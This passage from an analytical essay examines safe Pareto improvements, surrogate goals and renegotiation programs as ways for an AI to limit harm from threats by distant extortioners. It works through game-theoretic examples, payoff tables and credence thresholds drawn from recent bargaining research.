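| Demand, no army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the same numbers as in the top left quarter of the first table, so by the second assumption the delegates will make the same demands as before. If they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without armies. They believe they have done badly, but each country's true payoff is 1. Every other outcome has the same true payoffs as the corresponding outcome with armies.

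An agreement that both countries will refrain would also give each of them 1, but a country that would otherwise have gotten the desert unopposed would get 1 instead of the 2 it still gets under the SPI. The countries can adopt the SPI without estimating the chance of war, though an estimate shows the size of the benefit. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. The SPI raises this to 1.

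The countries must adopt this SPI jointly. If only one of them disarmed, the other could send an army and gain 5 while the first lost 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore have each country instruct its delegate to play the altered game if the opponent's instruction is analogous, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. They prove that every SPI is the result of an equilibrium between such instructions, as long as each player would by default get at least the minimum it can secure against hostile opponents. Each side must be able to read the other's instructions and be sure that the other's delegate will follow them.

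### Improvements that one player can make

A delegate in the Demand Game that treats a harmless clash as a war has a surrogate goal, because it dislikes an outcome that is not bad for the country it represents. Both delegates in that game need a surrogate goal. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI unilateral if only one player changes their delegate's options or payoffs and everyone else plays the game as usual.

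They illustrate this with two robots that share a resource. Each works on Project 1 or Project 2. The first robot can also steal from the resource or respect the rules, and the second, which manages the resource, can guard it or leave it open. The first robot always gains by stealing, so the second guards, and the only uncertainty is which projects they choose. The first robot's owner can forbid theft and tell her robot to value each honest outcome as much as the corresponding outcome with theft. The second robot sees the instruction and stops guarding, because guarding now only gets in the way.

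| Projects chosen by robots 1 and 2 | True payoffs with theft and guarding | True payoffs after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

The second owner's payoffs are 1 higher in every row, so their structure is unchanged for his robot. The first owner's true payoffs have a different structure, so she must have her robot pursue the old ones. Both owners do better whichever projects the robots choose.

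An owner who can bind her robot may still have reason to protect the other owner, even though ordering the robot to be honest and work on Project 2 would probably get her 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that others may already have bound themselves to resist that kind of pressure, out of a sense of fairness or to protect their reputations, and would have less reason to resist an SPI.

A surrogate goal against threats has the same form. The AI is like the owner before it adopts the goal and like the robot afterwards. It then acts on altered payoffs, but its original values still determine how good the outcome is. In the running example, switching from threatening suffering to threatening spheres affects the outcome only if the AI refuses, in which case the AI avoids the suffering and the extortioner is no worse off. This is true however often the AI concedes, so the surrogate goal is an SPI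 as long as the extortioner switches targets and neither side otherwise changes its behavior.

The two assumptions do not quite prove that the extortioner will switch. If the sphere takes slightly fewer resources to make than the suffering, threatening the sphere is better for the extortioner when the AI refuses but no better when the AI concedes. This is weak dominance, and the first assumption covers only strict dominance. Oesterheld and Conitzer do not extend it to weak dominance because removing weakly dominated actions in a different order can give a different result. An extortioner that sees any chance of refusal will still prefer the sphere, so the gap is probably harmless, but the argument then relies on a claim about the extortioner's beliefs.

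An agent can also make a one-sided change without giving anyone new goals. In the two-robot example, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) supposes that the first owner promises to be honest on whichever project she would have chosen as a thief. The paper calls this default remapping, since it turns each default choice into a different one. The counterpart for an AI is a concession-equivalent response rule. Default remapping assumes that others can find out what someone would have done by default, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider a strong assumption. It is more plausible for acausal threats, because an extortioner must already predict how the AI responds to threats of suffering before it has any reason to make one.

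The simplest one-sided change is to rule out an action, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. In their example, Alice is a contract lawyer who would normally slip loopholes into a contract with Bob, and Bob responds by insisting on a simple contract that suits neither of them. If Alice publicly promises not to use loopholes, Bob no longer has a reason to insist. If he then accepts a more flexible contract, each of them gets exactly one more point of payoff, whatever terms they then demand.

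It is hard to find an action that an AI facing extortion could give up to help in this way. If the AI gave up the ability to concede, the extortioner would lose its expected gain, so this would not be a Pareto improvement.

### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues study players who submit computer programs to act for them, where each program can read the other's source code. The players can still choose badly, as in their example of two AI assistants trying to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to the first assistant's principal and 1 to the second's, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. Each principal thinks the other has probably submitted a program that gives way to a firm demand, so each submits one that always insists on their own favorite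 slot. Both get nothing, because neither program is written to change its demand when it reads that the other will also insist.

A renegotiation program consists of a default, which is the program its owner would have submitted anyway, and a function that assigns a milder outcome to each bad one. When it meets another program, it works as follows.

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default.
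2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It applies both programs' functions to that outcome. If they give the same result, it plays its part in the milder outcome. Otherwise it does what its default would have done.

In the scheduling example, the defaults still demand the first and second slots. If both functions replace a failure to agree with the third slot, the meeting goes ahead and each principal gets 1 instead of nothing. Any agreement the defaults would have reached stays the same. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that replacing both players' programs in this way is always an SPI, but whether the players would want to do so depends on what they believe about each other.

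Each player writes a program separately, so the players need no joint contract. Each program works through the whole procedure before it acts, so the two programs do not exchange offers. But each program must be able to read the other's source code and recognize it as a renegotiation program, and the two functions must give exactly the same answer. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave the case of imperfect reading to future work.

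One player can therefore adopt a renegotiation program alone, but it benefits only if the other player has one too. If an AI adopted one and the extortioner did not, the AI would run its default and nothing would change. An AI that is going to refuse does so in both the bad outcome and the milder one, so the extortioner has to be the one that behaves differently, by making a sphere or doing nothing instead of creating suffering. Its own renegotiation program has to make it do this. A surrogate goal requires less of the extortioner, which only has to notice that another threat serves its purposes slightly better.

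### Token games

Programs that read each other's code are a poor model of governments or people, who cannot reveal their reasoning so completely. Token games avoid this problem by having the players first commit to act on the result of a symbolic game, in which moves have no effect of their own, and then settle their dispute by playing it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of two countries disputing a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim either the disputed part or the full seaway, which includes the other's territory, and can back its claim with either its navy or a diplomatic announcement. If only one country claimed the full seaway, it would provoke international outrage, so by default both claim just the disputed part. If one then sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets nothing. If both send their navies, each loses 10.

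To play the token game, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. They have promised to carry out a particular plan for each combination. If one paper reads "navy" and the other "announcement", both countries claim the full seaway, and a random draw determines which one sends a navy. With probability 2/3, the country that wrote "navy" sends one and gets 8, while the other loses 1. Otherwise the roles are reversed. On average, the country that wrote "navy" gets 5 and the other gets 2.

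| What the countries choose | Payoffs in the original dispute | Average payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First chooses navy, second announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each token payoff is 0.6 times the original plus 2, so the two games have the same structure, and the countries should choose in the token game as they would have chosen in the dispute. Neither country does worse in any row than it would have in the original dispute. Preserving the structure means keeping some danger, so if both countries write "navy", they actually fight over the disputed part half the time.

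The players do not have to read each other's minds or source code, and they can play the token game themselves, with their own goals. But they need a joint promise, a simultaneous exchange of messages, a source of randomness that both can see, and a way to check afterwards that each kept the promise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld do not consider a one-sided version, because a promise to act on the result of a token game makes little sense if the other player does not take part.

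### Payments and random games

The token game in the seaway dispute works only because the countries have options, such as both claiming the full seaway, that they would never use by default. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds three more kinds of promise that make token games possible more often.

Players can promise to pay each other depending on the result. In a version of Chicken, a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 5, and the other gets 1. The second driver can also concede, a humiliating option that gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. Nobody would concede by default. In the token game, the second driver concedes after losing and the first pays 3 in compensation, so the first ends up with 5 and the second with 3. Players can also promise to destroy some of their own payoff, which can be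 the only way to keep the token game in the same proportions as the original. They can also sell an outsider a security that pays out when the token game goes badly. The players always carry out the outcome with the highest total payoff and pay the buyer whatever this saves, so their gain is the sale price.

To see how often each approach works, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. They drew every payoff independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, then looked for SPIs of each type. The second column of figures shows the results under a stronger rule for removing bad actions, which also removes any action that is always worse than some random mixture of others.

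| What the players can jointly commit to | Games with an SPI | With the stronger rule |
|---|---|---|
| A single outcome | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| A single outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| Altered payoffs for delegates | 6.4% | 8.5% |
| Altered payoffs for delegates, with payments | 12.1% | 18.1% |
| A token game | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| A token game, with destroyed payoffs | 10.6% | 16.4% |
| A token game, with payments | 46.3% | 51.6% |

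Payments make by far the largest difference to token games, raising the share of games with an SPI from 9 percent to 46 percent. However, in 71 percent of the games where token games with payments offered an SPI, only one player could gain from it. The other would be no worse off but would have little reason to make the effort.

The experiment also measured how often players would disagree about which SPI to use. They had different favorites in 0.2 percent of all games with altered payoffs for delegates, the type of SPI closest to a surrogate goal, compared with 8.4 percent for token games with payments. This difference could matter a great deal to agents who cannot discuss the choice.

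The figures are a poor guide to how often an AI could defend itself against extortion. Payoffs in real threats are not independent random numbers. In the running example, the worst outcome for the AI is also the worst for the extortioner, and a concession transfers exactly 10 from the AI to the extortioner. All seven rows also assume that both players commit together, which a lone AI and a distant extortioner have no ordinary way to do.

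### What a lone AI could adopt

A lone AI can change its own goals and rules for responding to threats, but it cannot sign a contract with the extortioner. That leaves it three options: a surrogate goal, a default remapping that has the same effect, and a renegotiation program, which is useful only if the extortioner has a matching one. The formal results concern players who can see each other's instructions or code, or at least what the others have done, so applying any of these options to agents that have no contact is an extrapolation.

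In the robot example, the second robot has to know about the first robot's instructions before it decides whether to guard. An extortioner would need to know about the AI's surrogate goal in the same way, and it could learn this by modeling the AI, even though the AI cannot communicate with it. The AI can predict the extortioner in less detail, but it needs a rough idea of the extortioner's costs to choose a good surrogate. It must also adopt the goal earlier in logical time than the extortioner settles its policy, or the goal cannot influence the threat.

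Renegotiation requires each agent to model the other well enough to predict what its default would do, whether it is willing to renegotiate, and which milder outcome it has in mind. Threats can still fail between agents that predict each other this well. The assistants in the scheduling example predict each other perfectly but fail because their principals had already committed them to incompatible demands. Distant agents could end up in the same position after a commitment race, if the extortioner binds itself to carry out its threats and the AI binds itself to refuse before either has thought much about the other. Renegotiation could then limit the damage, but only if both had included it in their original commitments.

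They would also have to choose the same milder outcome without discussing it. The extortioner might replace suffering with a sphere, some other waste of resources, or nothing. Doing nothing would save it 2 and be the most obvious choice, but an AI that expected this would have less to fear from refusing, so the extortioner might not agree to it. If one agent chooses spheres and the other chooses doing nothing, the procedure returns both to their defaults, and the extortioner creates the suffering.

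Token games look much harder to play by prediction. Each agent could perhaps predict what the other would write on its piece of paper, and they could use the digits of a mathematical constant as a shared source of randomness. But the countries in the seaway dispute draw after they have chosen, whereas a distant agent could look up the digits first and choose accordingly. This would change the structure of the token game, removing the reason to expect the agents to play it like the original. The AI could build monuments as a rough equivalent of payments, but it would have to infer the result of the token game to know how many it owed. Neither agent could observe whether the other had kept its promise, so each would have to predict that as well.

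Of these constructions, only a surrogate goal or an equivalent response rule would work without the extortioner adopting anything. The extortioner can be entirely selfish and unaware of SPIs, but it must predict what the AI now cares about.

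## Whether a distant extortioner could know about the surrogate goal

A surrogate goal deflects a threat only if the extortioner believes that the AI has it. In his Center on Long-Term Risk post on deflecting threats, Baumann notes that a threatener chooses a threat based on what he believes about the target's goals, whether or not the belief is true. If Bob, the threatener, wrongly thinks that Alice cares about preventing platinum spheres, he will threaten to make one. If she does care but he doesn't believe it, he will threaten to kill her. Alice is then no worse off than she would be without the surrogate goal, because she kept her original goal.

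Alice can try to convince Bob by announcing the change. Baumann thinks this is easier before she makes it, since afterwards she has a strong incentive to keep her dislike of spheres secret. A lone AI cannot announce anything to a distant extortioner. Baumann also suggests that an agent might spend some resources on its surrogate goal to establish credibility, but an extortioner outside the AI's causal reach would never see the spending. It could learn about the AI's goals only by working them out for itself.

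### How sure the extortioner has to be

Let *c* be the probability the extortioner assigns to the AI having the surrogate goal. Suppose the AI concedes half the time to threats against anything it cares about, so a threat of suffering is worth +4 to the extortioner. Suppose also that an AI without the surrogate goal ignores threats to make spheres, and let *k* be what the extortioner loses by making such a threat.

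If the AI has the surrogate goal, a threat to make a sphere gains the extortioner 10 half the time and loses it *k* half the time, for an average of 5 − *k*/2. If the AI lacks the goal, the extortioner simply loses *k*. The sphere is therefore at least as good a threat as the suffering when

*c*(5 − *k*/2) − (1 − *c*)*k* ≥ 4,

which rearranges to *c* ≥ (4 + *k*)/(5 + *k*/2).

| Extortioner's loss from making the sphere (*k*) | Expected payoff if the AI has the surrogate goal | Payoff if it does not | Credence needed |
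|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4 | −2 | 100% |
| 1 | +4.5 | −1 | 91% |
| 0 | +5 | 0 | 80% |

If making the sphere costs as much as creating the suffering, an extortioner with any doubt about the surrogate goal will threaten suffering, and one that is certain of it will be indifferent between the two threats. A slightly lower cost for the sphere would make the certain extortioner prefer to threaten the sphere, but it would barely help with one that has doubts. At a cost of 1.9, the extortioner still has to be 99 percent sure.

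The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda proposes compensating for this doubt with a higher cost ratio, but this doesn't help much in the running example. Even a sphere that costs nothing to make allows only 20 percent doubt. A sphere that the extortioner enjoyed making would lower the threshold further, but the extortioner would then make it anyway, and the AI would be paying it to stop.

The threshold also depends on the probability *p* that the AI concedes to a credible threat. If *p* is above 1/6, a free sphere requires a credence of 1 − (1 − *p*)/(5*p*). This is 98 percent for an AI that concedes nine times out of ten, but only 20 percent for one that concedes one time in five, because an extortioner that expects mostly refusals saves more by switching to a threat that takes no resources to carry out. If *p* is below 1/6, the AI was not worth threatening before, so compensation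 could only attract threats.

The AI could instead compensate the extortioner by conceding to sphere threats more often. If it concedes 60 percent of the time, the threshold for a sphere that costs 2 falls from 100 percent to 83 percent. By its original values, the AI then loses 6 on average instead of 5, still far less than 55. It could also concede less often to threats of suffering, as Oesterheld and colleagues suggest for breaking ties. If an AI with the surrogate goal concedes to those threats 45 percent of the time, the threshold is about 91 percent, the same as for halving the cost of the sphere.

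All these figures assume that the extortioner must choose between threatening suffering and threatening to make a sphere. If making spheres takes no resources, it could threaten both, in case the AI cares about spheres. Suppose that doubling the threat, either by making the sphere twice as large or by adding a sphere to the suffering, raises the chance of a concession from one half to three quarters. The larger sphere is worth 7.5*c* to the extortioner and the combination is worth 4 + 3*c*, so its credence that the AI cares about spheres must reach 89 percent before it will leave suffering out of the threat.

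### What the extortioner could find out

An exact simulation of the AI would reveal the most, including which sphere the AI dislikes, how much it cares, and how it responds to threats. Baumann expects that advanced AI might make faithful simulations of the other party possible, which would let a threatener verify a change of goals. But a distant extortioner could not obtain the AI's code, so it would have to reconstruct the AI from what it knows about physics and how civilizations develop.

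Small errors in this reconstruction would matter much more for the surrogate goal than for the original one. Suppose the simulated developers choose a diameter of 42.83 cm and the real ones chose 42.82 cm. The simulated AI would be just as averse to suffering as the real AI, but the extortioner would threaten to make a sphere that the real AI doesn't mind. Oesterheld thinks any multiverse is too complicated for us to expect to know much about it. A superintelligent extortioner would know more than we do, but it could not observe the AI's region any better than we can observe the extortioner's.

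The extortioner could also reason about what AIs of a certain kind would do. According to *acausal trade*, a superintelligence might conclude that other superintelligences exist because greater intelligence is useful for many goals. The entry compares this to how people know that there are others with similar goals, problems and minds whom they have never met. An extortioner might similarly conclude that an AI that cares about distant suffering has a use for a surrogate goal, and that a sensible AI would choose something rare.

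The extortioner can infer from this that the AI probably has a surrogate goal, but not what the goal is. Suppose the extortioner somehow knows that the AI dislikes a sphere of a particular metal, no more than a meter across, with a diameter in whole tenths of a millimeter. With 10,000 diameters and 60 metals to choose from, a single guess has one chance in 600,000 of being right. The extortioner would also have no reason to measure in millimeters.

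The least detailed approach is to treat the AI as one draw from a population. A reader's comment under the forum post *acausal normalcy* treats the commenter's own values this way, as only one sample among countless others for inferring what agents across the universe want. An extortioner that knows nothing about an individual AI would set *c* equal to the share of AIs that have a given surrogate goal. That share can be small even if most AIs have some surrogate goal. If 95 percent have one, but their choices are spread evenly over twenty objects, *c* is less than 5 percent for each. To reach even the lowest threshold in the table, 80 percent of them would have to choose the same object.

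An AI might then be tempted to skip the surrogate goal and rely on other AIs having it. If nearly all similar AIs have the goal, an extortioner that judges by the average will threaten to create spheres even when its target does not care about them, and the target can refuse without losing anything. But AIs that reason alike would all be tempted to do this, and extortioners would foresee it and go back to threatening suffering.

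### A surrogate goal that strangers could guess

The AI and the extortioner both have an interest in settling on the same surrogate, since the AI wants to deflect the threat and the extortioner gains a little by switching if the AI compensates it. Oesterheld discusses how agents can coordinate without communicating. In one example, 20 people each receive a letter offering a billion dollars to everyone who replies, but only if exactly five do. If they all reply with the same probability, their best choice is 1/4, which succeeds about 20 percent of the time. If the letters are numbered from 1 to 20, they can succeed every time by having numbers 1 to 5 reply.

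Exact copies of one person could pick any five numbers and be confident that the others would pick the same ones. People who are less alike need a Schelling point, an option that stands out to all of them. Many Schelling points are conventions, such as driving on the right, and Oesterheld notes that agents across the multiverse cannot use these. Baumann's platinum sphere is a poor choice by this standard because its size would not stand out to anyone. But its obscurity also keeps it from interfering with the AI's other goals.

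A surrogate goal about wasted resources might be easier for the extortioner to guess. Oesterheld and colleagues had an agent care about burned money, and a lone AI could similarly care about the extortioner destroying the resources it would otherwise have used to create suffering. Every extortioner has resources it would rather not lose, so it could guess this goal without knowing the AI's history. Because waste is common, the AI would have to care only about waste meant to carry out a threat. More seriously, carrying out the surrogate threat would use up exactly as many resources as carrying out the original, so the surrogate works only if the extortioner is certain that the AI has this goal. The AI could object just as strongly to half as much waste, which would lower the required confidence to 91 percent, but then the extortioner would have to guess the fraction as well.

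The AI might also let the extortioner choose the object. Concession equivalence does not require a new preference, so the AI could adopt a general rule for threats to bring about any harmless outcome. It would respond to such a threat as it would to a threat of suffering that would take somewhat more resources to carry out. The extortioner would then only have to believe that the AI follows this rule. The AI would have to infer which outcome the extortioner had chosen and what resources it would take, but it has to infer the original threat in much the same way.

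An indirect surrogate goal is whatever surrogate the AI would choose after working out all the details. It has a similar appeal, because an extortioner could work out the choice too if it depends only on reasoning and not on accidents of the AI's history. However, the best surrogate depends partly on which one extortioners expect, and they should expect the one AIs choose. Many objects could meet both conditions equally well, in which case reasoning would not single one out. Baumann speculates that the ideal surrogate could make up for being hard to identify by being more attractive to threaten in other ways. In the running example, a lower cost could make up for at most 20 percentage points of doubt.

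The AI also has to think about extortioners in some detail to choose a surrogate goal they would expect, and doing so might weaken its bargaining position.

### Many targets and many extortioners

The choice is harder if many AIs care about the same thing. Baumann imagines that Alice's relatives also want her to live, and that each adopts a different surrogate goal. A threatener may then prefer the original threat to kill Alice, because it pressures the whole family, while a threat against one surrogate goal pressures only one person.

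The same could happen to AIs in separate regions. Suppose ten of them care about suffering anywhere and reason so similarly that they all concede or all refuse. A single threat of suffering, which costs 2 to carry out, influences all ten. If they concede half the time, the extortioner's expected gain is 49. If each AI has its own surrogate goal, the extortioner needs ten objects to influence them all, and at 2 each its expected gain falls to 40. Each object would have to cost a tenth as much for the extortioner to be indifferent between threatening suffering and threatening the surrogate goals. If all ten AIs share one surrogate goal, one object is enough and the expected gain is 49 again.

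Sharing is less attractive to AIs whose original goals only partly overlap. Suppose one AI cares about all suffering and another cares only about the suffering of minds like its own. If both adopt the same surrogate goal, the second AI becomes vulnerable to threats that would otherwise have influenced only the first. Baumann therefore wants agents with similar original goals to have similar surrogate goals, and agents with very different original goals to have very different ones. Formally, he proposes an isometric mapping, which preserves distances. If *m*(*g*) is the surrogate for goal *g*, and *d* measures how far apart two goals are, then

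*d*(*m*(*g*), *m*(*h*)) = *d*(*g*, *h*)

for every pair of goals *g* and *h*.

Many mappings from goals to surrogates could satisfy this condition by keeping the distances the same, just as a map of a city preserves distances up to scale whichever way one turns it. Agents who cannot communicate would first have to agree on how to measure the distance between two goals, and would then need a Schelling point to choose the same mapping. Baumann considers this a difficult coordination problem and sees no obvious solution.

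He also worries that agents would have reason to depart from the mapping. An agent might choose a rarer surrogate goal so that fewer threats affect it, or a more common one if the agents who share it are powerful enough to prohibit threats. Neither reason seems strong for lone AIs. An AI with a rare surrogate goal would mostly receive threats against its original goal, because extortioners would not guess the rare one, and lone AIs cannot jointly enforce a ban on threats against a distant extortioner.

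Having many extortioners creates a different difficulty, since they will vary in what they know and in which threats they find hard to carry out. If a share *s* of the extortioners who would threaten the AI switch to the surrogate, the AI's expected loss from each threat is 55 − 50*s*, or 30 if half of them switch. Making the surrogate threat easier to carry out would persuade more of the doubtful extortioners, but it would also give a larger gain to those already convinced. The AI would have to set one cost ratio for all of them without knowing how their beliefs vary.

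### Verification without observation

Agents who can observe one another do not always need to know each other's minds. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that others can verify afterwards by observing what the players did. If a country promises to keep its navy in port, others can see whether it does, and if it does not, a court can punish it or its reputation can suffer. They think nearly any outside enforcement of a commitment requires this kind of verification. By contrast, they expect that players who give their delegates altered goals would have to make the delegates' decision-making highly transparent to be believed.

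A lone AI and a distant extortioner cannot verify anything afterwards, because neither sees what the other did and no court has access to both regions. Token games fail for the same reason. A surrogate goal needs no enforcement if the AI really has it, but the extortioner can only learn that it does by understanding how the AI makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld wanted to avoid relying on that kind of transparency.

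Some defenses require the extortioner to understand more than the AI's present goals, and renegotiation requires the most. The programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues study read each other's source code, so a player can tell how the other's program would have responded to a different program. In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk explains that without this ability, an agent that offers a milder outcome might worry that the other side is exploiting the offer by demanding more than it otherwise would have. The Center leaves open whether surrogate goals could avoid this problem. If developers gave their AI a surrogate goal and let it do all the bargaining, others might only have to verify that the AI's goals had changed.

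Checking whether an AI has a surrogate goal seems easier than working out what it would have done without one, because a detailed enough model of the AI would include the goal. To predict what the AI would have done without it, the extortioner would have to remove the goal from its model and decide what else would have been different. For example, the AI's developers might have made it more willing to concede if they had not been relying on a surrogate goal to limit the damage. Even an extortioner with a perfect model of the real AI could be unsure which alternative to compare it with.

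The comparison is simpler if the extortioner only needs to know that the AI now treats the two kinds of threat alike. In one of the designs that Oesterheld and colleagues tested, a language model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and responds to the translation in a separate context that need not mention surrogate goals. If detection and translation are perfect, the model is certain to treat both threats the same way. An extortioner that knew an AI was built like this would not have to predict both responses and compare them.

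Sauerberg and Oesterheld give examples in which a player can credibly reveal what they would do by default, such as when everyone knows the player will copy a public figure or follow the advice in a forthcoming paper. A lone AI could attempt something similar by basing its response on a mathematical procedure that any capable agent could run. But an extortioner that ran the procedure would learn whether the AI would concede, and a surrogate goal is of little use against an extortioner that can predict refusals.

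### Whether very capable predictors would know enough

Despite these difficulties, an extortioner that can threaten a lone AI might also be able to discover its surrogate goal. It has already inferred, without any contact, that such AIs exist, care about distant suffering, would recognize its threat, and might give in. With enough computing power, it could simulate the histories of many civilizations and find what share of their AIs follow a general rule for surrogate threats. That share could be high if superintelligent AIs tend to reach the same conclusions about bargaining.

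However, an extortioner needs much less knowledge than this to threaten suffering. Oesterheld considers evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution the most important ways to learn about the values of distant agents. An extortioner might well learn from them that many civilizations, and so many of their AIs, dislike suffering. But they wouldn't help it identify a particular platinum sphere, and they probably wouldn't help much in predicting a bargaining rule that a few developers chose deliberately.

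The extortioner also has little incentive to investigate. If the sphere is free, being certain that the AI has the surrogate goal raises the extortioner's expected payoff from 4 to 5. If the sphere costs 2, the extortioner gains nothing from knowing. The AI would lose 50 less if the extortioner found out, but the extortioner has to do the research. An extortioner that threatens a huge number of AIs could use the same research for all of them, so it would have more reason to study a rule that many AIs share than one AI's private choice of object.

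Better prediction can also make the surrogate goal less valuable. An extortioner that knows the AI well enough to identify an arbitrary surrogate goal can probably also predict when the AI would refuse, so it would carry out few threats for the goal to make harmless. The goal is most useful against extortioners that know about it but cannot predict the AI's response. An extortioner that reasons about a whole population of AIs could be in this position. It might know that nearly all of them follow the same rule for surrogate threats and that about half concede, but not whether a particular AI would concede. This would require AIs that have never communicated to settle on the same rule.

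## Whether both sides would have reason to go along

Suppose the AI and the extortioner know each other well enough for an SPI to work. By definition, the SPI leaves each of them at least as well off as their original strategies would have. Either might still refuse it, because one agent's willingness to use an SPI may change how the other bargains.

In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes three risks that could deter an agent from using a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). The other side may accept the SPI and bargain harder, decline it and bargain harder anyway, or insist on a different SPI.

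### Harder bargaining

Suppose Alice and Bob each demand a share of a pie, and they fight if their demands add up to more than the whole. By default each demands half, so they agree. They then adopt an SPI that replaces any fight with a milder conflict. Bob now has less to lose if their demands are incompatible, so he demands 70 percent. If Alice still demands half, she ends up in the milder conflict instead of getting half the pie. That is better than the fight those demands would otherwise have caused, but Bob would not have demanded so much without the SPI. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

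Alice could make her agreement to the SPI conditional on Bob demanding no more than he would have without it. But this condition does not protect her if Bob declines the SPI and still demands 70 percent, perhaps because he thinks that anyone who wants to make conflicts less harmful must be afraid of them. An extortioner could likewise infer from a surrogate goal that the AI fears executed threats, since an AI that did not would have little need for one. The extortioner might then demand more monuments while continuing to threaten suffering.

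The Center answers that Alice has little reason to expect Bob to bargain harder if she offers the milder outcome only to people who don't bargain harder against users of SPIs. The offer is what gave Bob a reason to bargain harder, and he would lose it by doing so. This seems right if the milder outcome is his only motive, but it is less reassuring if he simply believes that people who use SPIs are weak.

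### Disagreement over which SPI to use

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the third risk the SPI selection problem. *Update for readers*, a forum post that explains the work of DiGiovanni and colleagues, gives an example in which two parties could hold a lottery for a territory instead of fighting over it. One party accepts only a lottery that gives it the same chance of winning as the war would, while the other insists on even odds, and they fight if neither gives way.

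Finding an SPI can also be difficult. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under some assumptions about how delegates play, the task is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. Two agents who search separately might therefore find different SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player could accept any SPI the other demands, as long as no further SPI would improve on it, but if both players do this, neither proposes one.

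A surrogate goal mostly avoids the selection problem because the AI chooses the surrogate on its own, and the extortioner only has to decide whether to threaten it.

### Participation and foreknowledge independence

Alice would be more willing to accept an SPI if she knew it had not raised Bob's demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk has two working definitions of this condition. Both require that the SPI itself not change an agent's demands, so an agent who applies it to a strategy of demanding half still demands half.

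An agent is participation-independent if it makes the same demands it would have made had the other side declined the SPI. It is foreknowledge-independent if it makes the same demands it would have made had it known in advance that the other side would decline.

In the Center's example, an agent demands 60 percent of the pie whether or not the other side takes part, so it is participation-independent. But it would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known the other side would decline, so it is not foreknowledge-independent.

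If Bob is this agent, he demands 60 percent whether or not Alice accepts the SPI. Accepting it therefore does not weaken her position, and it may spare her a fight. The Center finds the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, although some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that it prevents new conflicts with people who decline SPIs. Suppose Alice never uses SPIs and always demands half. If Bob also demands half, they agree. If he demands 60 percent because he expected her to use an SPI, their demands add up to 110 percent and they fight, with no SPI to reduce the harm.

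An AI facing threats bargains harder by conceding less often. Suppose the AI in the running example would concede half the time if it expected only threats of suffering. Because it has a surrogate goal, it expects extortioners to threaten spheres instead, and it decides to concede to either threat only a quarter of the time.

| How often the AI concedes | Extortioner's expected payoff from either threat | AI's expected loss if the threat is a sphere | AI's expected loss if the threat is suffering |
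|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | +4 | 5 | 55 |
| A quarter of the time | +1 | 2.5 | 77.5 |

The AI is participation-independent, because it concedes equally often whichever threat the extortioner chooses. It is not foreknowledge-independent, because it would have conceded half the time if it had known that the extortioner would threaten suffering. By conceding less often, it saves 2.5 against an extortioner that switches to spheres but loses a further 22.5 against one that does not, so the change is worthwhile only if at least nine in ten extortioners switch.

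The extortioner's expected payoff has fallen from 4 to 1, and the extortioner can't restore it by ignoring the surrogate goal once the AI has settled its policy. But suppose that, earlier in logical time, the extortioner resolves to ignore surrogate goals. If the AI takes this into account, it goes back to conceding half the time, and the extortioner again expects 4. A foreknowledge-independent AI would give the extortioner no such reason to ignore surrogate goals. Participation independence may therefore be too weak a condition for agents who predict each other.

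### Why each player might prefer to renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player would choose to use a renegotiation program, which replaces the outcome of failed bargaining with a milder one. The players reach a subjective equilibrium, in which each chooses the program with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs about which program the other will submit. Those beliefs can be wrong, so the players can still make incompatible demands even when each chooses sensibly given what it believes.

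The proof relies on three main assumptions:

- The players choose their programs independently of each other.
- Each program can read the other's source code.
- Each player is certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. If two programs do not end up renegotiating, each treats the other as it would have treated the default program inside it.

Alice can use any program she might have submitted as the default in a renegotiation program. If her program and Bob's do not renegotiate, she gets what she would have gotten anyway, because by the third assumption Bob's program responds as it would have to her default alone. If they do renegotiate, she does at least as well as under the defaults. She therefore never expects to lose by renegotiating, whatever probabilities she assigns to Bob's possible programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player who expects to do equally well either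 way will choose to renegotiate.

This argument gives both players reason to renegotiate but leaves the selection problem unsolved. To reduce it, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each player's program name a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule, the selection function, picks an outcome from the overlap that the players cannot jointly improve on there. The players should have little reason to argue about the rule, because a player can make up for an unfavorable one by naming fewer outcomes. Agreeing on the rule is more like agreeing on a programming language, though distant agents would still have to guess the same rule.

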